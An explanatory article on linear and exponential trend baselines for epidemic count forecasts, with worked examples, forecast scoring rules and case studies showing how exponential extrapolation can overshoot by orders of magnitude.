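# Linear and exponential growth baselines for count forecasts, and why their predictions can explode within weeks

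## Counts, growth rates and the simple models used as baselines

A count forecast is a prediction of how many events, such as disease cases, deaths or hospital admissions, will be recorded on a future day or in a future week. Hospitals and health departments use these forecasts to plan staff and supplies, and shops use similar methods to decide how much to order. *Forecasting Based on Surveillance Data* (Held and Meyer, 2018) traces model-based epidemic forecasting to 1971, when Baroyan and colleagues predicted the course of influenza in the main cities of the Soviet Union. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has run influenza forecasting challenges since 2013 and has supported a similar hub for COVID-19 since 2020. CDC's *Behind the Model* describes the hub's forecasts of hospital admissions over the next two weeks.

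A simple way to forecast a count is to extend its recent trend, either by a constant number per day (linear growth) or by a constant percentage per day (exponential growth). Forecasters mostly use these rules as baselines that a more elaborate model ought to beat. The exponential rule can overshoot by orders of magnitude within weeks, which matters when judging a model that beats it.

### Five days of counts

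Suppose a city records 20, 26, 29, 41 and 48 new cases of a disease on five successive days. Each figure is that day's incidence, the number of new events in one period. Adding them up day by day gives the cumulative count: 20, 46, 75, 116, 164. Subtracting each total from the next recovers the incidence, so the two series hold the same information. But each cumulative total includes all the earlier counts, so a chance excess on day 2 is still there on day 5. Fitting a curve directly to cumulative counts can therefore make the results look more certain than they are. *Inferring generation-interval distributions from contact-tracing data* avoids this problem by fitting daily incidence.

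A forecaster who uses data through day 5 to predict the count on day 8 has a horizon of three days. The training window is the recent data to which the forecaster fits the model, here all five days. The forecaster has to choose how long this window is. In *Spatiotemporal Dynamics, Nowcasting and Forecasting of COVID-19 in the United States*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020) fitted their models to nine days of data to predict the next seven, because nine days gave the smallest squared errors. In *Estimating epidemic exponential growth rate and basic reproduction number*, Ma (2020) simulated an epidemic and fitted its growth rate over longer and longer windows. Chance strongly affected the estimates from short windows, while long windows included weeks in which growth had already slowed. Ma concludes that no reliable method exists for choosing the window.

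### Why compare with a baseline at all

A forecast error is hard to judge without a baseline. Held and Meyer tested five statistical methods on 213 weekly forecasts of influenza-like illness in Switzerland. One week ahead, the best method had a typical error of 1,769 cases, compared with 5,010 for a naive rule that used only data from the same calendar week in earlier years. Over a horizon of 30 weeks, however, the naive rule scored better than every model on two of the three measures.

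Forecasts outside epidemiology can also fail to beat a simple baseline. *Low-hanging fruit*, a chapter of an open forecasting textbook, cites Morlidge's finding that, across several businesses, half of the forecasts were no better than assuming no change. The EPIFORGE guidelines, *Recommended reporting items for epidemic forecasting and prediction research*, call for researchers to compare their results with a benchmark and justify their choice of benchmark.

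### The three rules

The flat baseline has no parameters to fit and predicts that every future value will equal the last one observed. After day 5, it predicts 48 for day 6 and every later day.

The linear trend adds the same number of events each day. In symbols, with C for the count, t for the day and E(C) for the expected (mean) count:

E(C) = a + b·t, with Var(C) = σ²

The second part means that the scatter around the line is equally large on every day, whatever the count. Forecasters fit the line by least squares, choosing the a and b that minimize the sum of squared distances between the line and the data. The exact formula for the slope b is the sum of (t − mean t)·(C − mean C) divided by the sum of (t − mean t)², which for the five days gives 71/10 = 7.1, and a is 11.5. Here b is a number of cases, so the forecast rises by 7.1 cases a day, to 54.1 on day 6.

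The log-linear trend is a straight line for the logarithm of the expected count:

log E(C) = a + b·t, with Var(C) = E(C) = exp(a + b·t)

The logarithm is the natural one. Exponentiating turns the sum into a product, so the expected count changes by the same factor, exp(b), each day. The assumption about the variance is called the Poisson assumption, after the standard distribution for counts of independent events, whose variance equals its mean. The standard deviation is then 5 when 25 cases are expected and 10 when 100 are expected. Real counts are often overdispersed, meaning they vary more than this, as US COVID-19 deaths did in spring 2020.

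Fitting this model is called Poisson regression with a log link. The expected count on day t is μ = exp(a + b·t). No closed formula gives the best a and b, so the software searches for the values that maximise the sum over all days of C·log μ − μ. This sum is the logarithm of the probability of the observed counts, leaving out a term that does not depend on a or b. For the five days, the search gives a = 2.78 and b = 0.221, with an expected count of 60.7 on day 6.

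A common shortcut is to fit a line to the logarithms of the counts by ordinary least squares, as *Epidemic curves made easy using the R package incidence* does. On these five days the shortcut also gives a slope of 0.221, but the two methods can disagree more on other data because they weight small and large counts differently. *The R0 package* favours Poisson regression because case counts are whole numbers. The shortcut also fails if any day has no cases, since zero has no logarithm.

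Wang and colleagues use these two formulas, linear and log-linear, as baselines for US counties, but their C is the cumulative count. Their linear rule therefore predicts a constant number of new cases per day, with no growth in incidence. The exponential rule still predicts exponential growth in incidence, because when a total grows by a fixed percentage a day, the daily additions grow by that same percentage.

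### From growth rate to doubling time

The slope b of the log-linear trend is the growth rate, usually written r. With r = 0.221 per day the expected count goes up by a factor of exp(0.221) = 1.247 each day, or 24.7%. (The percentage is always a little larger than r itself, because of compounding.) The doubling time is the T for which exp(r·T) = 2, so

T = ln 2 / r = 0.693 / r

which here is 0.693/0.221, or 3.1 days.

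Loi, Muroni and colleagues (2026), in *Transmission Dynamics and Control of the 2025 Lumpy Skin Disease Epidemic*, fitted the same log-linear model to weekly outbreaks of this cattle disease on Sardinian farms. They estimated a growth rate of 0.366 per week, which is a doubling time of 1.89 weeks. They initially assumed Poisson counts, with a negative binomial model, which has an extra parameter for scatter, as the alternative if the data were overdispersed. African swine fever spread more slowly in Vietnam in 2019. *A spatiotemporal analysis of the spread of African swine fever in Vietnam* reports a slope of 0.073 per week, which is 7.6% weekly growth and a doubling time of about 9.5 weeks.

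A negative r describes decline, and the same formula, with the minus sign of r dropped, gives the half-life. Roach (2022), in *Empirical Model of Spring 2020 Decrease in Daily Confirmed COVID-19 Cases*, found a half-life of 27 days for daily cases in King County, Washington, as the first wave declined between late March and mid-June 2020.

### Why exponential growth is a natural first guess

Suppose each infected person infects two others in about three days. Twenty new cases today lead to 40 new cases in three days and 80 in six. The doubling time stays the same however many cases there already are, as long as nearly everyone an infected person meets can still catch the disease.

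The standard way to write this down is the SIR model, which divides a population into susceptible, infectious and recovered people. With S and I for the susceptible and infectious shares of the population, β for the transmission rate and γ for the recovery rate, the infectious share changes at the rate

dI/dt = β·S·I − γ·I

Early on, S is close to 1, so the right-hand side is approximately (β − γ)·I. Because I then grows in proportion to its own size, it grows exponentially at rate r = β − γ, and new cases per day grow at the same rate. Ma shows that adding a latent stage, in which people are infected but cannot yet infect others, changes the formula for r but leaves the early growth exponential.

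In the invented city, if people stay infectious for five days on average (γ = 0.2 per day), a growth rate of 0.221 implies β = 0.421. The ratio β/γ, about 2.1, is the basic reproduction number, the average number of people whom one case infects when everyone is susceptible. After 164 infections in a population of a million, 99.98% of people are still susceptible, so S has barely changed. As immunity builds up, S falls and growth slows. *Refining Reproduction Number Estimates to Account for Unobserved Generations of Infection* cites a rule of thumb from White and Pagano that growth can be treated as exponential until the cumulative number of infections reaches the square root of the population, which is 1,000 infections for a million people.

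Roach goes further and argues that the exponential model should be the null hypothesis for every epidemic model. It has a plausible mechanism and only two parameters, both easy to interpret, and epidemiologists have used it for a century. He quotes Merritte Ireland, who wrote in 1928 that on a logarithmic scale the weekly increase of the 1918 influenza "would plot out as a straight line". But Roach says forecasters should fit the model separately for each place, and start a new fit whenever policy, behaviour or the virus changes the rate of transmission.

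A structured model represents some of the factors that shape the trend, such as the number of people still susceptible, the situation in neighbouring places, or delays in reporting. Wang and colleagues' model, for example, relates a county's new infections to its infectious and susceptible residents, its control measures and its residents' movements, with effects that vary by location.

### Measuring the error

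Suppose the next three days in the city bring 57, 66 and 81 new cases.

| | Day 6 | Day 7 | Day 8 | MAE | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 57 | 66 | 81 | | |
| Flat baseline | 48 | 48 | 48 | 20.0 | 22.3 |
| Linear trend | 54.1 | 61.2 | 68.3 | 6.8 | 8.0 |
| Log-linear trend | 60.7 | 75.7 | 94.4 | 8.9 | 9.7 |

The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the forecast errors, ignoring their direction. The flat baseline is off by 9, 18 and 33, so its MAE is 60/3 = 20.

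The root mean squared error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared miss. For the flat baseline, it is the square root of (81 + 324 + 1,089)/3 = 498, or 22.3. Squaring gives large misses extra weight: the miss of 33 makes up 55% of the sum of absolute misses used in the MAE but 73% of the sum of squared misses used in the RMSE. Held and Meyer point out that a forecaster minimises the expected squared error by reporting the mean of the predicted distribution, and the expected absolute error by reporting its median. Both measures are in cases, so large places dominate any average over places. This is one reason to score logged counts instead, the subject of *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2023).

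MAE and RMSE judge a single number. Most epidemic forecasts now come with a statement of uncertainty, typically a prediction interval, which is a range that should contain the outcome with a stated probability. Under the Poisson assumption, an expected count of 60.7 on day 6 gives a 95% prediction interval from 46 to 76, and the observed 57 falls inside it. (This treats a and b as known exactly, so an honest interval would be wider.)

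Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside such intervals. If 19 of 20 outcomes fall inside their 95% intervals, coverage is 95%, as it should be. If only 14 do, coverage is 70% and the intervals are too narrow. Forecasters can get high coverage just by making the intervals very wide, so they need a score that also penalizes width.

The weighted interval score (WIS) does that. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, build it from the interval score, which for an interval with lower end l, upper end u and nominal coverage 1 − α is

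IS = (u − l) + (2/α)·(distance by which the outcome lies outside the interval)

The WIS combines several such intervals with the miss of the median. With K intervals, median m and outcome y,

WIS = [½·|y − m| + the sum of (α/2)·IS over the K intervals] / (K + ½)

The day 6 forecast has a median of 60 and an 80% interval from 51 to 71. If this is the only interval scored, the observed count of 57 falls inside it, so the interval score is the width, 20, and the weighted interval score (WIS) is (1.5 + 2)/1.5 = 2.3. If there had been 75 cases, 4 above the interval, the interval score would have been 20 + 10·4 = 60 and the WIS 9.0. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub uses 11 intervals, from 10% to 98%.

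With many evenly spaced intervals, the WIS approaches the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). The CRPS is the area under the squared difference between the forecast's cumulative distribution and a step that jumps from 0 to 1 at the outcome. If a forecast puts half its probability on 50 cases and half on 60, and 57 occur, its CRPS is 0.25·7 + 0.25·3 = 2.5. A forecast that put all its probability on 50 would have scored 7, and one that put it all on 60 would have scored 3. For such single-value forecasts, both the CRPS and the WIS equal the absolute error, so both scores are in cases and lower is better.

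Evaluators often compare a model with a baseline by reporting its relative weighted interval score (WIS), scaled so that the baseline gets 1. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) gives 0.61 for the Forecast Hub's combined forecast of US deaths, or 39% less error than the baseline.

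## A worked example: nine days of counts extended by four weeks

Suppose a health department counts 20, 24, 23, 29, 31, 36, 40, 43 and 50 new cases on nine successive days and wants to forecast the daily count one, two and four weeks later. The upward trend is clear and the scatter around it is small, so a trend forecast should be easy.

### Fitting the two trends

The days run from 1 to 9. Their mean is 5, and their squared distances from 5 add up to 60. For the linear trend, multiply each count by its day's distance from 5 and add the products:

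−4·20 − 3·24 − 2·23 − 1·29 + 0·31 + 1·36 + 2·40 + 3·43 + 4·50 = 218

The slope is 218/60 = 3.63 cases a day. A least-squares line passes through the mean of the data, here 32.9 cases on day 5, so its value on day 0 is 32.9 − 5·3.63 = 14.7.

The exponential trend uses the same calculation on the logarithms of the counts. The products add up to 6.738, so the growth rate is 6.738/60 = 0.1123 per day. At that rate, the trend grows 11.9% a day and doubles every 6.2 days. The mean logarithm is 3.451, which puts the line at 3.451 − 5·0.1123 = 2.889 on day 0. *An interactive tool to forecast US hospital needs* describes a planning tool that uses the same regression on logarithms, but for cumulative cases.

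| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count | 20 | 24 | 23 | 29 | 31 | 36 | 40 | 43 | 50 |
| Logarithm of count | 2.996 | 3.178 | 3.135 | 3.367 | 3.434 | 3.584 | 3.689 | 3.761 | 3.912 |
| Linear fit | 18.4 | 22.0 | 25.6 | 29.3 | 32.9 | 36.5 | 40.2 | 43.8 | 47.4 |
| Exponential fit | 20.1 | 22.5 | 25.2 | 28.2 | 31.5 | 35.3 | 39.5 | 44.1 | 49.4 |

Both curves stay within 3 cases of the data. The RMSE over the nine days is 1.7 cases for the line and 1.1 for the exponential. R², the share of the variation in the counts that a curve reproduces, is 0.97 for the line and 0.99 for the exponential.

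The line is below the counts at both ends and above them in the middle, so the counts may curve upward. But nine points are too few to show what kind of curve it is. *Forecasting the 2001 Foot-and-Mouth Disease Epidemic in the UK* fits a growth model with a parameter p, which equals 1 for exponential growth and is lower for sub-exponential growth, in which the percentage growth rate falls as the count rises. With 10 days of data, the confidence interval for p ran from about 0.5 to 1.0, so the data were compatible with either kind of growth. With 20 to 30 days, the estimate settled near 0.6, clearly below 1.

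Extending the two curves past day 9 gives these forecasts, with the flat baseline for comparison:

| Days ahead | 7 | 14 | 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat baseline | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Linear trend | 73 | 98 | 149 |
| Exponential trend | 108 | 238 | 1,146 |

Two curves that differ by 2 cases on day 9 differ by almost 1,000 four weeks later. The fitting method explains little of this gap. Poisson regression gives about 1,150 for the last figure, and least squares on the raw counts gives about 1,160.

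### What happens if growth slows

Suppose the true growth rate starts at 0.1123 per day and falls linearly to zero over the next three weeks, because people become more careful, the authorities intervene or immunity builds up. The logarithm of the count then rises by the area under the growth rate, which is a triangle with a base of 21 days and a height of 0.1123, so the increase is ½·21·0.1123 = 1.179. The count therefore grows by a factor of exp(1.179) = 3.25, from 49.4 to 161, and stays there.

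| Days ahead | 7 | 14 | 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual expected count | 95 | 141 | 161 |
| Exponential forecast ÷ actual | 1.14 | 1.69 | 7.14 |
| Linear forecast ÷ actual | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.93 |

At one week, the exponential forecast is 14% too high, which is closer than the linear forecast, at 23% too low. At two weeks, the exponential forecast is off by 97 cases, slightly more than the flat baseline's 91. At four weeks, it is seven times too high.

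The linear forecast is only 7% off at four weeks, but this is luck. It is 30% too low at two weeks, and the gap then narrows because the actual count stops rising while the line keeps rising. The line crosses the actual count on the 31st day, and at eight weeks it gives 251 cases, 56% too many.

### The overshoot formula

Write μ₀ for the expected count today, r for the growth rate that the forecaster assumes, and r̄ for the average of the actual growth rate over the next h days. The forecast is μ₀·exp(r·h) and the actual expected count is μ₀·exp(r̄·h). Dividing one by the other gives

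overshoot = exp[(r − r̄)·h]

The starting count cancels, so the overshoot does not depend on whether the place is a village or a country. If the fitted curve starts from the wrong level today, that error multiplies the overshoot. The actual growth rate averages 1.179/28 = 0.0421 per day over the four weeks. The fitted rate is 0.0702 higher, and exp(0.0702·28) = 7.1, as in the table.

A few more values show how quickly a modest gap turns into a large error:

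| Gap in growth rate, per day | 7 days | 14 days | 28 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1.15 | 1.32 | 1.75 |
| 0.05 | 1.42 | 2.01 | 4.06 |
| 0.10 | 2.01 | 4.06 | 16.4 |
| 0.20 | 4.06 | 16.4 | 270 |

The gap between the fitted and actual growth rates tends to widen with the horizon because growth has had more time to change. If the actual rate falls steadily from r to zero over D days, the exponential forecast at a horizon of h days, up to D, is too high by a factor of exp(r·h²/(2D)). Doubling the horizon quadruples the exponent, which is why the forecast in the example looks reasonable at one week but is far too high at four.

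The forecast would have overshot by more if growth had stopped or reversed instead of slowing. At four weeks, it would have been 23 times the actual count if growth had stopped on day 9, and 93 times if the count had begun to halve every two weeks.

The same compounding makes the final size of an epidemic hard to predict. In *Epidemic Forecast Follies*, Krapivsky and Redner simulated epidemics in which each case at first infects 2.5 others, and that number is multiplied by a random factor between 0.9 and 1 in every round of infection. The most likely total was about 10,000 infections, but totals ranged from a few thousand to more than ten million. When they used factors between 0.95 and 1 instead, the most likely total rose to about 70 million.

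### The slope was never the main problem

To state the uncertainty of the exponential trend, a forecaster would normally start with the standard error of the slope. The logarithms scatter around their fitted line with a standard deviation of 0.046, and dividing this by the square root of 60 gives a standard error of 0.006 per day. If this were the only source of error, the 95% interval for the expected count at four weeks would run from about 730 to 1,800. The actual count was 161, far below this range.

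This standard error is probably too small, because the nine counts are smoother than real ones usually are. Under the Poisson assumption, counts of this size would give a standard error of 0.023. But the gap between the assumed rate and the actual average rate is 0.070, three times the Poisson standard error and almost twelve times the original one. More data of the same kind would shrink the standard error but not the gap.

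Long extrapolations work well when the growth rate stays constant. Britton and Scalia Tomba (2018), in *Estimation in emerging epidemics*, simulated 1,000 Ebola-like outbreaks in which each case infected 1.7 others on average. They stopped each outbreak at 4,500 reported cases and predicted the count six weeks later. An outbreak growing at 0.0387 per day becomes about five times as large in that time. In 95% of the simulations, the prediction was between 10% too low and 12% too high. Multiplying the current count by exp(42·r), where r is the daily growth rate, did only slightly worse. The simulations did not include changes in behaviour, which they think probably begin early in outbreaks of serious diseases.

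Real forecasts have failed in this way. *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths* (Ray, Brooks and colleagues, 2022) describes one model in the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub that was alone in predicting rapid growth at the start of the Delta wave in July 2021. It had the best relative WIS of all the models then. It went on predicting growth as the wave began to wane, and a few weeks later it had the worst. Another model's performance followed much the same pattern in the Omicron wave of January 2022. These reversals also hurt combined forecasts that gave more weight to recently successful models, because the weights rose just as those models began to fail.

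### Why the mean explodes before the median

Accounting for uncertainty in the growth rate can raise the mean forecast. Suppose the rate over the next 28 days is equally likely to be 0.05 above or 0.05 below the fitted 0.1123. The lower rate gives 283 cases and the higher rate gives 4,647. Their mean is 2,465, more than double the 1,146 forecast at the fitted rate, because the higher rate adds far more cases than the lower rate removes.

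With a normal distribution for the rate, with mean r and standard deviation s, the effect has an exact size. The logarithm of the count after h days is then normal too, with mean m = log μ₀ + r·h and variance v = s²h². The median count is exp(m). To find the mean count, average exp(x) over the normal distribution of x, which means integrating a function whose exponent is x − (x − m)²/(2v). Completing the square turns this exponent into

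m + v/2 − (x − m − v)²/(2v)

The last term is that of another normal distribution, which integrates to 1. What remains is exp(m + v/2), so

mean = median · exp(s²h²/2)

The median grows exponentially with the horizon, but the mean grows faster than any exponential because its exponent contains the square of the horizon. With s = 0.05, the mean is 6% above the median at one week, 28% above it at two weeks and 2.7 times the median at four weeks. At eight weeks the mean is 50 times the median, and the outcome has an 8% chance of exceeding the mean.

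The mean forecast can rise even when the median forecast falls. With a median growth rate of −0.02 per day and again s = 0.05, the median forecast falls every day, while the mean forecast falls for eight days, then rises, and returns to today's count after 16 days. Four weeks ahead, the median is 43% below today's count and the mean is 52% above it.

The gap between the mean and the median depends on how s is estimated. With the standard error of 0.006 from the nine counts, the mean exceeds the median by only 1.4% at four weeks. With the Poisson figure of 0.023, it exceeds the median by 23%. A realistic s also has to cover future changes in the rate, so it is larger. The choice between reporting the mean, which is the better forecast under squared error, and the median, which is better under absolute error, then matters much more.

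Differences in infection rate between people or groups have a similar effect on real epidemics. *Addressing the Herd Immunity Paradox Using Symmetry, Convexity Adjustments and Bond Prices* (2020) considers infection rates that vary at random around an average. Early on, total infections grow faster than they would if every group had the average rate, because the fastest-growing groups soon account for most of the total.

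The Forecast Hub faced this problem in practice when it combined forecasts from many teams. Each team submits quantiles, the values that the outcome should stay below with stated probabilities. The Hub at first averaged the teams' figures at each quantile, but switched to the median in July 2020. Ray and colleagues found that the two methods scored about equally in most weeks, but that the mean occasionally failed badly when a single team submitted an extreme forecast. One such failure came in February 2021, when teams' forecasts differed by orders of magnitude because of a large spike in Ohio's reported deaths, which the data providers later spread over earlier dates. However, the median's forecasts of cases tended to be too low, and the mean did better in that respect.

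### How the linear trend fails

A straight line's slope reflects the whole training window, so the line lags when growth is speeding up, and a longer window makes it lag more. On day 9 the fitted exponential is rising by 5.5 cases a day, while the line adds 3.6, roughly the exponential's pace on day 5. If the growth rate had stayed at 0.1123, the count after four weeks would have been 1,146, nearly eight times the linear forecast of 149.

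In a decline, the linear trend has a more basic problem, which is that it eventually predicts negative counts. If the nine counts are reversed, so that they fall from 50 to 20, the slope is −3.63 cases a day and the line reaches zero about five days after the last observation. It predicts −7 cases one week ahead and −83 four weeks ahead. The exponential trend predicts 9.2 cases after one week and 0.9 after four.

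Forecasting on a logarithmic scale rules out negative values, and Hyndman (2014), in *Forecasting within limits*, recommends it for any quantity that has to stay positive. The alternative is to replace negative forecasts with zero, as the Forecast Hub does with the lower quantiles of its flat baseline. However, a linear trend adjusted this way still predicts that the disease will vanish on a particular day next week.

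The exponential trend can also be badly wrong in a decline, but only by a limited number of cases. If the count stopped falling and stayed at 20, the four-week forecast of 0.9 would be too low by a factor of 23, but by only 19 cases. In growth, an error of the same factor exceeds 1,000 cases. Any score measured in cases therefore penalizes the exponential trend much more for missing a peak than for missing the end of a decline.

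### Spring 2020

Heroy (2020), in *Metropolitan-scale COVID-19 outbreaks*, made this comparison with real data from the first weeks of the US epidemic. He fitted linear and exponential trends to reported cases through March 25 in 95 metropolitan and smaller urban areas with at least 50 cases, then predicted the counts for March 26 to 30. The exponential trend fitted the earlier data better in 92 of the 95 areas, but in 34 of those 92, the linear trend predicted the new counts with a smaller squared error.

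For most areas, the exponential forecasts were too high and the linear ones too low. The exponential forecast was nearly always closer one day ahead, but the linear one was closer more often than not five days ahead. In the invented example the switch comes later, with the exponential forecast closer up to nine days ahead and the linear one closer from the tenth day on.

New York was the extreme case. The exponential forecast was far above the reported counts within five days, and the linear forecast was below them. *COVID-19 Outbreak* (Thompson, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2020) gives the city's own figures, which explain the timing of the errors. Diagnoses rose from an average of 274 a day in the week of March 8 to 5,132 a day in the week of March 29, which works out to a growth rate of 0.14 per day and a doubling time of five days. They peaked in that later week, one week after the physical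 distancing orders of March 22. Another four weeks of the earlier growth would have given about 255,000 cases a day, more than the 203,792 that the city recorded in total between February 29 and June 1.

Some of the growth before the peak came from increased testing, as commercial laboratories began testing in mid to late March. Heroy also warns that the expansion of testing biased his fits. A growth rate fitted to such data reflects both the spread of the virus and the increase in testing, and both can change within days.

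Blanco, Stafford and colleagues (2021), in *A simple model for the total number of SARS-CoV-2 infections*, extended the comparison to 28 countries and longer horizons. They fitted several curves to cumulative cases, starting with the first five days and adding one day at a time, and projected the total on a fixed final day each time. The exponential curve fitted the early data fairly well, with a mean R² of 0.957. But when projecting more than 14 days ahead, it gave more than double the actual total in 17 countries. In 15 countries, at least one projection was wrong by a factor of more than 10,000.

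The exponential curve fitted to Portugal's first ten days of data projected 34 million cases in a country of 10.3 million people. The actual total was 23,683. By the overshoot formula, a factor of 10,000 requires an exponent of 9.2, which a gap of 0.2 per day produces in 46 days. Gaps of that size are plausible when the first few counts are tiny and rise steeply. The same problem produced errors above 1,000 in forecasts for US counties.

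A quadratic curve, in which the cumulative total grows with the square of time, did much better. Its projection for Portugal was 24,957, and its worst overshoot in any country was 3.3. Under this curve, the daily count grows by a constant number each day, so it amounts to a linear trend in new cases. In this study, the linear trend was therefore more accurate than the exponential one at horizons of several weeks, although the two were about equally accurate up to ten days ahead.

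The comparison somewhat favors the quadratic curve, however. For countries where the epidemic had already slowed, Blanco and colleagues set the final day at the point where the quadratic curve stopped fitting well. This excluded the period in which the curve would have failed, and they expect it to forecast poorly once a wave ends. The choice of final day cannot explain 10,000-fold errors in the exponential projections, but it makes the quadratic curve look more reliable than it would have been for a forecaster who did not know when the wave would end.

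## US counties in 2020: an exponential baseline with errors above 1,000

An exponential trend can be badly wrong even one day ahead. In a study of US counties, its average one-day-ahead error was above 1,000 cases, compared with 44 for a straight line fitted to the same data.

### The counties and the four methods

Wang and colleagues used confirmed cases and deaths reported between April 8 and September 3, 2020, for 3,104 counties in the 48 mainland states and the District of Columbia. They fitted four methods to nine days of data at a time, predicted the next seven days, and averaged the errors over 119 dates.

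Two of the methods are the linear trend and the log-linear trend with the Poisson assumption. Both extend each county's cumulative count without using data from other counties. Each county has its own level and slope, so the exponential baseline has 6,208 parameters, and each pair is estimated from nine numbers.

The third method, which the study calls EM for "epidemic method", is a single regression for the whole country:

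log(expected new cases) = β₀ + β₁·log(active cases the day before)

For deaths, it uses active cases from 14 days earlier. Two counties with the same number of active cases get the same forecast, even if cases are rising in one and falling in the other.

The fourth is their own model, the space-time epidemic model (STEM). It starts from the same regression but lets β₀ and β₁ vary smoothly over the map, so neighbouring counties get similar values and the estimates for a county with few cases can use data from its neighbours. It also includes the share of residents still susceptible, whether a stay-at-home order was in force a week earlier, how much people were travelling a week earlier, and twelve county characteristics, such as population density, income inequality, hospital beds and the share of people without health insurance. Because of the one-week lag, a forecaster already has the stay-at-home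 and travel data needed for a seven-day forecast. After the first day, the model uses its predictions for each day as inputs for the next.

Active cases are confirmed cases minus deaths and recoveries. Few states reported recoveries, so Wang and colleagues assumed that a fixed share of active cases recovers each day.

For each date and horizon they computed the RMSE over the 3,104 counties, and then averaged the daily figures:

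| Average RMSE | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 | Day 6 | Day 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Infections** | | | | | | | |
| Linear | 43.8 | 59.9 | 76.1 | 93.3 | 112.0 | 132.7 | 155.3 |
| Exponential | >1000 | >1000 | >1000 | >1000 | >1000 | >1000 | >1000 |
| EM | 44.3 | 81.5 | 119.2 | 158.0 | 197.8 | 239.2 | 282.4 |
| STEM | 35.5 | 53.7 | 72.2 | 91.6 | 111.3 | 131.8 | 154.6 |
| **Deaths** | | | | | | | |
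| Linear | 2.07 | 2.76 | 3.42 | 4.09 | 4.81 | 5.56 | 6.34 |
| Exponential | >1000 | >1000 | >1000 | >1000 | >1000 | >1000 | >1000 |
| EM | 1.76 | 3.05 | 4.33 | 5.63 | 6.97 | 8.35 | 9.80 |
| STEM | 1.41 | 2.20 | 2.93 | 3.62 | 4.28 | 4.93 | 5.63 |

The study's error formula uses the symbol for new cases, but the figures look more like errors in running totals. The linear rule adds a constant number of cases a day, so its error in new cases would hardly grow 3.5-fold within a week, while its error in the total would, because the daily errors add up.

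### The straight line does almost as well as STEM

One day ahead, STEM's error on infections is 19% below the linear baseline's. The gap shrinks to 5% at three days and 0.5% at seven, a difference of 0.7 cases. Wang and colleagues do not report how much the errors varied from date to date, so the seven-day gap could easily be due to chance. STEM's advantage on deaths is larger, at 32% one day ahead and 11% seven days ahead.

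EM has a larger error than the linear baseline on infections at every horizon, and by day 7 its error is 82% larger. On deaths, EM beats the linear baseline only on day 1, although Wang and colleagues write that both EM and STEM outperform the other methods there.

STEM may lead early partly because a least-squares line need not pass through the latest total, which the forecaster knows exactly. Suppose a county's new cases rise by 10 every day, so that its total curves upward. A line fitted to nine daily totals then lies 47 cases below the latest total and 92 below the next day's, so about half of the one-day error is already present on the latest day. Forecasting the next day by adding the fitted slope to the latest total would remove that half. STEM and EM avoid this problem because they start from the latest recorded counts.

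The nine-day window, chosen for its low prediction errors, may also have helped STEM. Wang and colleagues do not mention choosing a separate window for the baselines or using separate dates to choose the window, and a shorter one might have suited the linear baseline better.

They did not test a flat baseline, which adds the latest daily count of new cases, or the latest week's daily average, to the total every day. The linear rule is similar, but it averages over nine days and starts from the wrong level. A flat baseline would have been a harder test than the exponential one. Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, scored forecasts of weekly cases one to four weeks ahead against a flat baseline. Only seven of the 22 teams' models beat it for states and territories, and 11 beat it for the country as a whole.

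Wang and colleagues also ran a simulation, where STEM's advantage over the linear trend was much larger. They generated 100 artificial epidemics, each starting with one case in 420 counties on March 15, and fitted STEM and the linear trend, but not the exponential trend, to 14 days of data. Seven days ahead, the RMSE on infections was 13.6 for STEM and 24.9 for the linear trend. At 28 days, it was 61 and 216. But the equation that generated the epidemics has the same form as STEM, with smooth surfaces over the map and the same kinds of county characteristics, so STEM only had to estimate the coefficients. STEM's seven-day error was 45% below the linear trend's on the artificial data and 0.5% below it on the real data. The figure from the real data is the better guide to how much the added structure improved case forecasts.

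### A first case on the last day of the window

Wang and colleagues report the exponential errors as ">1000" in all fourteen cells and do not explain them. The method they describe suggests that the cause lies in the counties with the fewest cases.

If a county has no cases for eight days and its first case on the ninth, Poisson regression has no finite best slope for the log-linear trend. The trend should give an expected count near 1 on day 9 and near 0 on the days before. If the curve passes through 1 on day 9, a slope of 2 per day gives an expected count of 0.14 on day 8, and a slope of 5 gives 0.007. Every steeper slope fits better, so the quantity that Poisson regression maximises, the sum of C·log μ − μ, keeps rising towards −1 without reaching it.

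Correia, Guimarães and Zylkin (2019) prove in *Verifying the existence of maximum likelihood estimates for generalized linear models* that a Poisson regression has no finite best estimate exactly when some linear combination of its explanatory variables is zero on every observation with a positive count, zero or negative on every observation with a zero count, and negative on at least one of them. For this county, the combination is t − 9, which is zero on day 9 and negative on the eight days before.

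The condition also shows how rare the problem is. Apart from corrections, a cumulative count never falls, so a county that has reported a case stays above zero. Once the window holds two days with positive totals, the combination would have to be zero on both, and a straight line that is zero on two days is zero on all of them. Each county therefore causes trouble on one forecast date, the day of its first case. (A window with no cases at all has no finite estimate either, but there the fitted counts only shrink towards zero, which is a sensible forecast.)

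Software usually returns a slope anyway. Santos Silva and Tenreyro (2009), in *On the existence of the maximum likelihood estimates for Poisson regression*, warn that standard programs do not check for the problem and may report spurious estimates. The estimate depends on when the program stops searching. Köll, Kosmidis and colleagues (2021), in *Bias reduction as a remedy to the consequences of infinite estimates*, give an artificial example in which the true coefficient was −10 and the program stopped at −20.9, with a standard error of 2,242. A stricter stopping rule would have moved the estimate further from −10 and increased the standard error.

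A county forecast depends heavily on when the algorithm stops. Once the slope is steep, the usual algorithm raises it by 1 in each round, which multiplies the seven-day forecast by exp(7), or about 1,100. If the program stops at a slope of 20 per day, it forecasts 485 million cases, or exp(20), for the next day and about 6 followed by 60 zeros for a week ahead.

Correia and colleagues recommend dropping the observations that the regression predicts perfectly, here the eight zeros. This works well when the researcher wants the other coefficients, as economists studying trade often do. But a forecaster needs the slope, which cannot be estimated from the one remaining observation.

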